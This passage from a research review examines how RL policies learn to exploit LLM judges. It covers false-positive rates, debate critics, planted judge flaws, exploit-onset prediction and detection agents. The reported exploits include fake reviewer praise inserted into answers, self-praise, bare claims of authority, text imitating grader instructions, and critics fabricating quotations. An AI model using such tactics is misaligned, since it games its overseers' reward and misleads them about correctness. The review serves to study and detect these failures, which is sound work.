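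An MCC of 1 means that the judge always agrees with the key, and 0 means that its verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is correct. For the 1,000 answers in the earlier example, the MCC is 0.59. The MCC also depends slightly on the accuracy of the answers, but if that judge's error rates stay constant, it stays between 0.60 and 0.62 at any accuracy from 0.50 to 0.75. Kenton and colleagues saw the MCC fall steadily with a lone judge, which a change in accuracy over that range could hardly cause.

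### Checking the ordinary explanations

The last section listed reasons a judge may seem to accept more wrong answers even when the policy is not exploiting it. The studies deal with most of them.

The mix of wrong answers can shift toward questions on which the judge has always been lenient. To control for this, Wang computed the fooled fraction on only the 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every initial sample. For the 0.5B policy, it was 0.83 under the 3B judge and 0.37 under the 7B judge, almost the same as on all the problems.

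Zhou's experiment is the only one in which the judge could change during training, because the policy grades itself. Zhou therefore also scored the trained policies' wrong answers with a frozen copy of the original model. The frozen copy's FPR still rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a subset of 128 questions.

Checker mistakes nearly spoiled Wang's first eight runs. The policies had learned to put the final answer after a marker of four hash signs, and the original checker looked for that marker. Some policies stopped writing the marker during training, so the checker counted right answers as wrong. Wang switched to a checker that uses the last number in the response when the marker is missing, and rescored the saved responses.

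The new checker also has a flaw, which accounts for the 5.7% of errors mentioned earlier. An AI agent and Wang each read the 300 disputed answers, all from pairings in which the answer format had drifted. Seventeen were correct, but the policy had put each one in a sentence that ended with a different number. For example, one response said that Bob can shuck 240 oysters in 2 hours, and the checker read the answer as 2. Twelve of the 17 came from the 1.5B policy under the 7B judge, where correcting for them lowers the fooled fraction from 0.41 to 0.37. The correction is negligible in every other pairing. It is largest for the strongest judge because that judge accepted fewer answers that really were wrong, so the checker's mistakes made up more of the total.

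### What the accepted wrong answers look like

The response to the pictures problem described earlier was wrong only in its final sum, and the 7B judge scored it 0.82. This response is typical of what Wang found.

Wang and the AI agent also read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but the checker had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan, such as a missing step, in 127 of them, an arithmetic mistake in 54, and a misread number from the question in 28. Accepted wrong answers were usually a little shorter than rejected ones, at 124 tokens against 146 under the 3B judge (a token is a word or part of a word). This differs from the common view that policies raise their judge scores by padding their answers.

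The judge accepts some wrong answers even before training against it begins. One question asks for the population of a city, and the right answer is 12,000. Before training, the 0.5B policy wrote two short, fluent, wrong solutions, and the 3B judge accepted one of them with a score of 0.32. At step 22, the policy wrote another, which calculated 3 × 2000 − 500 as 550, and the same judge gave it 0.68. GRPO could raise the scores just by making an existing kind of mistake more common.

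In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the policy began adding comments in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary opponent, that declared its solution sound. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them at 60%. The prompt contributed to this by mentioning an opponent named Bob who would examine the work, although the lone-judge runs had no opponent. The policy also relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed.

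In one example problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile in numerical order, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 would still be untyped and would come first, and arrived at 128. The correct count is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, and if not, it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The response then added several paragraphs of imagined reviews, including "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws." The judge repeated the policy's steps, including the unjustified assumption, and accepted the answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

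A person reading a few of these late responses would notice that something was wrong. But the wrong answers in Wang's runs look like ordinary student errors, and a reader would have to redo the arithmetic to find them. A practical reason to use the answer key is that it catches both kinds of response.

### Why accuracy on training samples is a poor gauge

In Wang's runs, held-out accuracy stayed flat or fell, but accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 policy-judge pairings before dropping again. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, training accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.39. A team that watched only the training log would have concluded that training with the judge was improving the policy's math.

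Most of that rise comes from how the policy chooses tokens. During training it samples each token from the probabilities it assigns, whereas Wang's held-out test always used the most probable token. Suppose a policy's most probable answer to a question is right, but sampling produces it only 40% of the time. If training raises that share to 70%, sampled accuracy on this question rises 30 points, although the policy's most probable answer hasn't changed. Wang calls this sampling sharpening.

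Wang tested for it by giving each policy the 200 held-out problems after 50 steps, once with random sampling and once always choosing the most probable token. Under the 3B judge, sampled accuracy was 13 points higher than before training for the small policy and 23 points higher for the larger one. Accuracy with the most probable tokens changed by 0.4 and 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The starting accuracies were two to three points lower than in the original log, and Wang did not find out why. This probably matters little, because the gains compare measurements made in the same way.

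Sharpening was equally visible at step 50 when the answer key supplied the reward, so it is not a sign of exploitation, but it can hide exploitation. Sharpening raises accuracy on the training samples whether the reward is good or bad. If the team uses those samples to measure verified accuracy, the acceptance gap looks smaller than it would if they measured the policy's best answers. An audit should generate answers the same way at every checkpoint.

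### What training on the answer key changed

To find out how much the judge contributed to the flat accuracy, Wang ran the same recipe with rewards based on the answer key, twice for each policy, and tested the results on 500 held-out problems. After 150 steps, the 1.5B policy had gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the 0.5B policy had gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). The judge's reward therefore probably kept the 1.5B policy from improving. The 0.5B results don't support the same conclusion, because 150 steps may have been too few for any reward to help that policy.

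Wang reports the control runs' accuracy but not how often the judge would have accepted their answers, so the control can't show how much subtler errors alone would have raised the judge's false positive rate.

Zhou's control does include the judge's verdicts. Training on judge rewards raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat, while training on the answer key raised accuracy by about 3 points and barely changed the gap. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that the judge's reward caused the rise in disagreement. However, it comes from the 128-question subset and a policy whose accuracy was low by design, so subtler errors had little chance to appear. The control might give a less clear result in a run where training on the key raises accuracy from 40% to 80%.

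### The alarm usually sounds before accuracy peaks

A team that logs the disagreement has to decide whether to stop training when it rises. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, onset at a fooled fraction of 0.3 came before the ten-step stretch with the highest accuracy on the training samples. Wang concludes that the reward does not stop helping at onset. But much of that later accuracy came from sharpening, so these runs are weak evidence that the model was still learning from the judge after onset.

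The larger policy is a better example. Kenton and colleagues describe a steady decline in the judge's MCC, while held-out accuracy rose by at least six points before falling. The policy was probably learning and exploiting the judge at the same time. On average, the judge still favored right answers over wrong ones, so the updates improved the policy's math, but this preference weakened as the judge accepted more wrong answers. Stopping at the first drop in MCC might have given up some of the improvement, while waiting for the reward to level off would have meant training well past the peak in accuracy.

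So a rise in the disagreement is best read as a sign that the judge's reward carries less information about correctness than it did, but it doesn't show when accuracy will start to fall. Teams can measure accuracy directly and keep the best checkpoint only on known-answer tasks. Because they can't do this on judge-only tasks, Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how well a method holds its peak accuracy than on how high the peak is.

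### Which judges give way, and how fast

Wang's main question was whether the pace of exploitation depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy or on the quality of the judge alone. To separate the two, Wang compared a 0.5B policy under a 3B judge, about six times its size, with a 1.5B policy under a 7B judge, about five times its size. If the gap in size or ability set the pace, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long to exploit its judge. Instead, it reached onset 2.6 times sooner, and its fooled fraction ended at 0.82, against 0.41 for the 1.5B policy.

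That points to the judge, but twelve pairings are too few to settle this, as Wang acknowledges. The judge's AUC at the start correlated with the final fooled fraction at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Neither view could be ruled out for the pace. Kenton and colleagues also found that a weaker judge is exploited sooner. When they switched off their judge's reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words, the lone policy exploited it much sooner, as either view predicts.

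Judge size also doesn't reliably predict how often a judge will be fooled across model families. The three 7B or 8B judges in the table ended with fooled fractions of 0.37 (Qwen2.5), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo-2). Before training, the Llama and OLMo-2 judges had nearly the same AUC (0.84 and 0.83) and FPR. This supports the earlier point that an audit at step 0 is a poor predictor of how easily a judge will be fooled during training. A team therefore still needs to monitor training even if its judge did well on a benchmark.

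### Other judges accept many of the same errors

If a policy learns to exploit one judge, a different judge might still reject its wrong answers. Zhou had several models that played no part in training re-score the wrong answers from before and after it. The false positive rate (FPR) rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76 to 0.92 for Gemma-3-12B, and from 0.57 to 0.77 for a 14B model from the policy's own family. Requiring the original judge, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer lowered the FPR after training to 0.55, which was still higher than the 0.44 before training.

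These increases are smaller than the judge's own 25-point increase. A reference panel made of these models would therefore have detected the exploitation but underestimated it. Transfer was weaker in Wang's runs. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly affected a 3B Llama model, while answers from runs against the 3B and 7B judges had some effect on it, with fooled fractions between 0.07 and 0.36.

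Putting several judges into the reward did not solve the problem either. When Zhou trained the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The false positive rate of the 14B model, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.56 to 0.85. Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes answers look more plausible raises every judge's score. Any ensemble in which an extra favorable verdict never lowers the combined score has the same weakness. This argument simplifies by assuming that the judges share one plausibility signal, though their acceptances of wrong answers did correlate (0.29 to 0.38 between pairs).

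### Making the judge answer first

When Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, its FPR on the exploited answers was still 0.72. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer. On the same 128-question subset, the FPR fell to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

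The logic is simple. Suppose the judge solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer. It can then accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake itself, which happens no more often than it makes any mistake. So

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems

The judge solved 93% of the problems when it worked without seeing the policy's answer, so its FPR should be at most 0.07 if it recomputes each answer. Its FPR of 0.72 is about ten times that, which shows that the judge was still relying on the policy's answer even when told to recompute. A team could run the same test on an audit set. If a judge's FPR is far above its own error rate on the same questions, it is not really checking the answers.

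For the training experiment, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that this policy had little to gain from any reward in the format it had to use. Zhou did not train a policy on the version where the judge can see the policy's answer but gives its own first.

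Having the judge answer first is less effective than the drop to 0.012 suggests. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own works only if it can solve the task and the answer is short enough to match. Zhou saw this in a test on programming problems, where the judge chose the best of 16 candidate programs and unit tests decided which ones worked. Solving the problem first reduced the gap between the judge's opinion and the test results from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge. For a 1.7B judge, which got most of the problems wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. Extra computation may also explain part of the benefit. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that scored the policy's answers could write 256 tokens, while the one that solved the problems first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on.

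### Adding an opponent

Kenton and colleagues kept the judge unchanged and added a critic to the training. After the policy writes a solution, the same model, prompted as the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and casts 8 votes. If 6 go to the solution, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Both roles train the same model, and deployment uses only the solver's first response.

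With the critic, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. The peak was 72.6% with the lone judge and 77.3% for a policy trained on the answer key, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between them, or about 45%. That share is uncertain because the team trained on the answer key only once, whereas it averaged three runs with the lone judge and four with debate, whose word limits and prompts differed. If the answer-key run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. The paper's 99.87% probability that debate beats the lone judge is also too high, as the team acknowledges in the appendix, because it treats several responses to the same question as independent.

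The more important result is that accuracy did not fall after the peak, but the comparison with the lone-judge runs is confounded. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that learns more slowly may also take longer to exploit its judge. A lone-judge run at the lower learning rate would show how much of the sustained accuracy is due to the critic.

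The debate runs also test whether the policy's accuracy rises and falls with the judge's agreement with the answer key. With the weakened judge, both were lowest for a lone solver, higher for a solver with a critic, and highest for a solver that could also rebut the critic. The exception came when the team prompted both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors, which made the judge's verdicts less reliable than in ordinary debate, but accuracy peaked at about the same level. More disagreement between the judge and the key therefore does not always mean a worse policy, even when the judge is plainly open to manipulation.

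Critics can exploit the judge as well. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that when the critic's visible text had no length limit, the critic won by being verbose and accuracy collapsed. Capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Even with the cap, the critic used bold type and capitals, and against the weakened judge it made up quotations from the solution. An exploiting critic makes the judge reject correct answers, which raises the false-negative rate, so a team that logged only the FPR would miss it. Kenton and colleagues chose the MCC partly because it reflects both kinds of error.

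## Experiments with planted flaws and predicted exploits

In the runs described so far, nobody knew in advance which of the judge's mistakes the policy would exploit, or when. Wang dated the start of exploitation by a rise in the judge's false-positive rate, so those dates can't be used to test whether such a rise reliably signals exploitation. An experimenter who plants a flaw knows the cause of any exploitation that follows, and can date its start by tracking how often the planted behavior appears. The experimenter can then test a detector by comparing the time of its alarm with that date.

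### A judge with a built-in weakness

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL for this purpose. (The lead author is a different Wang from the one in the last section.) One judge applies the rubric and gives a clean score. Another looks only for a chosen feature, and returns 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

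reward = clean score + α × feature present

where α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. The team tried four features: certain favored words, polite closing phrases, a fixed three-part layout, and passages in which the response praises itself. They trained a policy with four billion parameters with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions to follow) and HealthBench. Each run had one planted feature, which makes eight settings.

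The team tracked two quantities to date the onset. The gap G(t) is the average difference between the reward and the clean score at step t. Shortcut prevalence M(t) is the share of responses with a reward of at least 0.99 that show the planted feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. M(t) tends to overstate how common the feature is among all responses, because a response with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that reward, while one without it needs 0.99.

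Onset is the first step at which the gap and prevalence, both smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Because any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, the team combined three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

| Training data | Planted feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio |
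|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

In the other two settings, polite closings on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench, the policy never exploited the bonus.

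Exploitation reduced how much the policy learned. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1, while those that learned polite closings or favored words ended at 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above where they started.

### Why the policy found some features sooner

The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good response (clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a bad one does. It covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 10% of good responses and 20% of bad ones praise themselves, the ratio is (0.1/0.9) / (0.2/0.8), or 0.44. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

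Wang and colleagues argue that a low odds ratio delays onset. GRPO reinforces whole responses, so a feature that often appears in good responses is reinforced with them, while one that appears mostly in bad responses is held back by their low clean scores. The six runs fit this explanation fairly well, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset.

However, the team's own test with other bonus sizes weakens the argument. They repeated two of the runs with α at 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship held at every size, but in their figures the run with the lower ratio has the later onset only at 0.5. At 0.3, the layout run had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the favored-words run on HealthBench had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133. At 1.0, the layout run had a ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while the favored-words run had a ratio of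 0.87 and an onset at step 70.

The bonus size had a clearer effect. As α rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the onset in the favored-words run moved from step 133 to step 70. But a larger bonus did not help the policy produce the layout, which was harder for it than the other features. When asked for each feature before training, the policy produced the words, the closings and the self-praise at least 95% of the time each, and the layout 66% of the time. In the layout run, prevalence took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size.

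The team suggests that exploitation did not occur in two settings because the features were too rare in those kinds of responses for the policy to come across them, and that longer training might have changed this, but they tested neither idea. Results from other planted flaws are consistent with their explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker with a flaw triggered by a single common word, which cut a policy's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a flaw triggered by a stock opening phrase, the success rate was 64.3%. When a flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because it gained too little on average.

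### A gap that moves for only one reason

The clean score cancels out when it is subtracted from the reward, so

G(t) = α × share of responses in which the judge finds the feature

With a bonus of 0.5, a gap G(t) of 0.10 means that 20% of responses have the feature. The gap changes only when that percentage changes, so it stays the same if the policy's accuracy changes, its mistakes become subtler or the questions get harder. These ordinary causes can change how much a judge disagrees with an answer key, so CHERRL cannot measure how often a changing gap would be a false alarm in a real run.

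A growing share of responses with a feature also does not always mean that the bonus caused the growth. The clean judge may score polite closings higher too, or good responses may tend to have them. The team trained policies without any bonus, which would have been the right control, but reported only their benchmark scores, not how often the features appeared.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which policies explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The program is small enough for a computer to work out exactly which facts decided each case, so every explanation has a true score. The researchers trained the policies on deliberately flawed scorers and compared the flawed scores with the true scores throughout training.

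One scorer checked that an explanation cited enough facts to settle the decision, but had no penalty for irrelevant ones. Its score on held-out cases reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67, because the policy learned to cite nearly everything. Another scorer checked only whether the explanation named the right decision, which it almost always did. Its score reached 1.00 within a few steps, and the true score barely changed, at 0.71. This second policy had little to learn from, because every response in a group got the same reward in 137 of 150 steps. Only the first policy exploited its scorer, but the final gaps between the score and the true score were similar, at 0.27 and 0.29, so the size of the final gap can't distinguish the two cases. In replications with other models and software, citing irrelevant facts nearly always did some harm, but the amount varied too much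 to predict.

### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues used their known onsets to test a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading the log and running calculations on it. The log contains the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the clean scores or the bonus. In successful cases, the agent compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, measured how common the change was at several steps, and then narrowed down when it began.

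The better of its two versions raised an alarm in all six exploited runs, on average 20 steps from the reference onset. Its largest error, 82 steps, came in the layout run, where exploitation grew gradually and the alarm still fell within the reference range. General-purpose coding agents given the same log also raised an alarm every time, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps, and one agent was 302 steps early in one of the self-praise runs. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps and could not compare steps, missed three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards did not help.

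The detection agent was better at identifying when the change began than why. One version placed the start of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of the reference, but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. Acting on that diagnosis would have led a team to fix the wrong part of the judge.

These results also don't measure false alarms, because the team scored the agent only on runs with exploitation. A detector that raised an alarm in every run would have missed nothing. The team could have tested for false alarms in the two settings where the policy never found the bonus. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) compares policies with and without exploitation, using a different detector that measures how little reasoning a policy needs to earn its reward. The detector's score rose sharply when a policy began to use a planted loophole, and it stayed flat or fell in a policy that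 did not.

A training log can't always show whether the scorer is accepting wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a scorer that accepts every right answer and possibly some wrong ones. Suppose two worlds have the same scorer and the same policy, but every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on what the scorer accepts, so the log is the same in both. A monitor that has only the log therefore raises alarms equally often in both worlds, and more logging doesn't help.

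The detection agent gets around this by using its own knowledge of what good responses look like. That knowledge is enough to recognize a sudden increase in self-praise, but it would help less with arithmetic errors like those in the previous section's word problems.

### Predicting the first exploit

In CHERRL, the experimenters plant the flaw in the judge, but in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted habits in the policy and did not modify the judges. They used 14 known patterns that can trick a judge without answering the question, such as meaningless symbols, a bare claim to be correct, or text that imitates an instruction to the grader. Some judges accept these patterns even though they have the reference answer. The tasks were math problems, and the judge's verdict was the only reward.

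Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. A pattern's exploitation rate is the share of these 200 responses that consist mainly of the pattern, are wrong according to the answer checker, and are accepted by the judge. Onset is a rise to at least five percentage points above the starting rate that lasts for two consecutive evaluations. Because the answer checker and the judge give separate verdicts, the measure can catch real errors by the judge, but it can also miss them. It misses any exploit outside the 14 patterns.

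The team predicted the first pattern the policy would exploit from its exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's FPR for the pattern

Exposure is the expected number of rewards a pattern earns per step when training begins. In one run, the policy claimed special authority in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted those claims 61% of the time. The policy gave an empty explanation in 0.59% of responses, and the judge accepted those 90% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the exposure is 3.3 for claims of authority and 1.4 for empty explanations. The policy exploited claims of authority first, although the judge accepted empty explanations more often.

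On its own, the policy produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, and control runs without planted habits showed no exploitation. The team therefore planted the patterns during a short stage of fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning, with each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They drew on *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), which found that having reward hacks in about 1% of the examples is enough for the behavior to resurface later in training.

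Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in two. In six further runs, the team planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked them differently. The policy exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first in all six.

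Onset also came earlier at higher exposure, at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. For the example above, the full formula predicted onset at step 82, with a range of 44 to 153, and it came at step 60. In all six two-pattern runs, onset was earlier than predicted by a similar proportion, so the formula is better for rough warning than for predicting the exact step.

A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge was right on 97.9% of a balanced sample of the policy's ordinary answers, but policies exploited it with all three random seeds on hard problems. Its predecessor was right on 93.3%, and policies exploited it with one seed. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with the planted patterns, which rarely appear in an ordinary accuracy test.

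Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where the more common but less accepted pattern came first, the more accepted pattern later replaced it. Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, only a response that the judge accepts even more often has an advantage. The patterns were planted, so the results don't show how often a larger policy would find such exploits on its own.

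### The same mistake on many questions

Exposure measures how often the judge accepts a pattern, but not how many problems the pattern works on. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated the effect of that number by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. The checker's error rate was the same in every run, and only the number of problems that shared a wrong answer changed.

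When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced the phantom rate, averaged over problems, from about 0.13 to 0.03. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the rate ended at 0.16 on average. The difference arises because all the problems share one set of parameters. Training on a problem where an answer is rejected pushes the network away from that answer on every problem, and training on a problem where it is accepted pushes the network toward it. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect. With the shared wrong answer, the final rate ranged from 0.02 to 0.56 across ten seeds, so the study is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

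This helps explain why a judge that accepts the same stock phrase on any question is more dangerous than one that accepts a different wrong number on each. So besides logging the FPR, a team can check whether the wrong answers the judge accepts have something in common across questions.

### Only hard questions produced exploitation

Lyu and colleagues also divided their problems by difficulty. Before training, the policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. Among the runs with planted habits, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Even a pattern with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread on the easy problems.

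Early in training, the judges accepted the same share of pattern responses on the easy problems as on the other set, 14.7%. The difference came from how GRPO compares responses to the same question. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, the advantage of each accepted response is √(7(1 − q) / 8q). (This version divides by the sample standard deviation, so the values are slightly lower than those in the first section.) An exploit that is the only accepted response of eight has an advantage of 2.5, but the advantage falls to 0.7 if the judge accepts five of the eight.

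Training can even discourage a pattern on easy problems. Suppose the judge accepts responses with the pattern 61% of the time. That is far above average on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all responses, but slightly below average on easy problems, where it accepts about 64%.

The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. All the runs used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters. Agents that use tools show a similar pattern. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more at games such as Wordle as the games got harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude models that never cheated on standard tasks cheated on 1.2% and 1.8% of harder ones. Both studies tested models without training them further, so they don't show whether larger advantages on hard questions cause this pattern.

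### The training schedule matters too

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied onset in 325 training runs on programming tasks. The policy could cheat by writing its own easy tests or by hard-coding the answers to visible tests, and onset was the step at which half of its responses cheated. Policies that cheated more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. This doesn't contradict the exposure results, which compare patterns within one run. In *SimHack*, the training set-up also varied between runs, and this affected how fast cheating spread.

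Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a small model. The simulator tracks the probabilities that a response to each task is correct, cheats or does neither, and learns how rewards on one task change those probabilities on the others. For eight new set-ups with a larger model, its median prediction of when cheating would begin was off by 11.3%. Predictions from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, because the onset varies so much between runs. The simulator needs runs in the same environment with cheating already labeled, so it can't replace monitoring on a new set of tasks.

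Two findings fit the account above. Sampling more responses per task made reward hacking start earlier, presumably because rare cheating was more likely to appear and be rewarded. Ordering tasks from easy to hard also made it start earlier than many other orders did. The team suggests that correct responses, which compete with cheating for reward, become scarce when the hard tasks are grouped together.

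### Choosing the audit questions

An audit set of questions that the policy usually gets right is poorly suited to finding exploitation, because it contains few wrong answers and resembles the conditions in which exploits did not spread. The audit should include questions that the policy solves only once or twice in eight attempts, and the team should report results on those questions separately.

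Audit questions can only reveal exploits that the policy has learned on other tasks, so they need to resemble the tasks on which the judge sets the reward. It is hard to define difficulty for a request to improve a letter, but an exploit's advantage depends on how often the judge accepts responses, which a team can measure without an answer key. If the judge accepts 20% of responses on the open-ended tasks, an audit set on which it accepts 65% is probably too easy.

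The team also has to recheck this match as the policy improves. Lyu and colleagues tested each policy only on the kind of problem it had trained on, so it is unclear whether an exploit learned on hard questions would also show up on easy ones.

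## Cases found by accident

*When the Judge Gets Played* describes an exploit that nobody planted, unlike those in the last section, which appeared because researchers had planted a flaw in the judge or a habit in the policy. Su was comparing reward mixes for a paper on combining rewards when one run's scores rose too fast to be believable. The case shows that exploitation can arise in ordinary training. It is poor evidence of how often that happens, because slower or milder exploitation would probably have escaped notice.

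### One run out of sixteen

Su trained four models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on four reward mixes each. One mix contained only math problems with verifiable answers, and another contained only questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The third was 45% math, 45% HotpotQA and 10% abstention data, and the fourth was 40% math, 40% HotpotQA and 20% abstention data. Abstention means declining to answer a question that has no answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the HotpotQA and abstention responses, and it could see the known answers for HotpotQA. It graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only "correct" earned a reward of 1.

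Su also tested the policies on 150 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that none of the runs trained on, and GPT-4o graded those answers too. Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the SimpleQA score stayed at about 5% for the first 400 steps and then rose sharply over the next few hundred.

Real learning is an unlikely explanation, since practice on HotpotQA can't teach a policy the unrelated facts that SimpleQA tests. For comparison, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a training method to make a 30B model better at factual questions, which raised its SimpleQA score from 18.9% to 28.3%. Both the reward and the test used GPT-4o with the SimpleQA grading prompt, as Su's did, so even some of that gain may come from the judge.

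Testing on new questions did not prevent the problem. It reveals whether a policy has memorized its training questions, but a style that raises the judge's scores will also raise them on new questions if the same judge grades the test.

### Comparing the judge with the known answers

Su's figures for this run conflict. In the training curves, the judge ends up accepting about 95% of answers on both SimpleQA and HotpotQA, but in the end-of-training results it accepts 31.3% on SimpleQA and 50.7% on HotpotQA. Su calls the second set the cleaner snapshot but doesn't explain the difference, which is far too large to come from the choice of 150 questions. The figures below are from the second set because Su ran all the follow-up tests on the responses behind it.

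To check the judge, Su counted how many responses contained the known answer or its significant words. The table gives the results on SimpleQA as percentages and numbers of responses. For the phantom rate, an accepted response counts as wrong if it doesn't contain the known answer.

| Policy | Judge accepts | Contains the known answer | Phantom rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% (8) | 8.0% (12) | 12% (1 of 8) |
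| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 31.3% (47) | 6.7% (10) | 85% (40 of 47) |
| Qwen3-4B, 45% math and 45% HotpotQA | 4.7% (7) | 10.0% (15) | 29% (2 of 7) |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% (6) | 4.0% (6) | 33% (2 of 6) |

Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but the table gives it as a share of all 150 responses. The table must be right, because a phantom rate of 85% means 15% of the accepted responses contained the answer, not 6.7%.

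The judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.7% before training (1 of the 138 responses that lacked the known answer) to 29% after training on HotpotQA alone (40 of 140). The number of responses containing the answer fell from 12 to 10, which could easily be due to chance. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the responses, but only 16.0% contained the answer, and the phantom rate was about 74%.

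Searching for the answer's words is a crude check, because it misses right answers that are worded differently and counts a wrong response as right if it mentions the right name. The second error seems to be common. In the mixed run, the judge rejected 10 of the 15 responses that contained the known answer, and a judge that was given the answer probably wasn't wrong about so many. But neither error could plausibly explain the difference between 1 phantom and 40.

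Random errors by the judge can't account for the result either. In Su's five repeat gradings, GPT-4o accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of the SimpleQA responses. On SimpleQA and HotpotQA, 95–97% of responses got the same grade all five times, so the judge's mistakes were mostly systematic.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted nearly empty responses, even though it had the reference answer.

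### What the policy had learned

On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses from the exploited run had section headings, against at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section called "Key context" that the policy had made up, against at most 13%. Its responses were also longer and used more bold type and bullet points.

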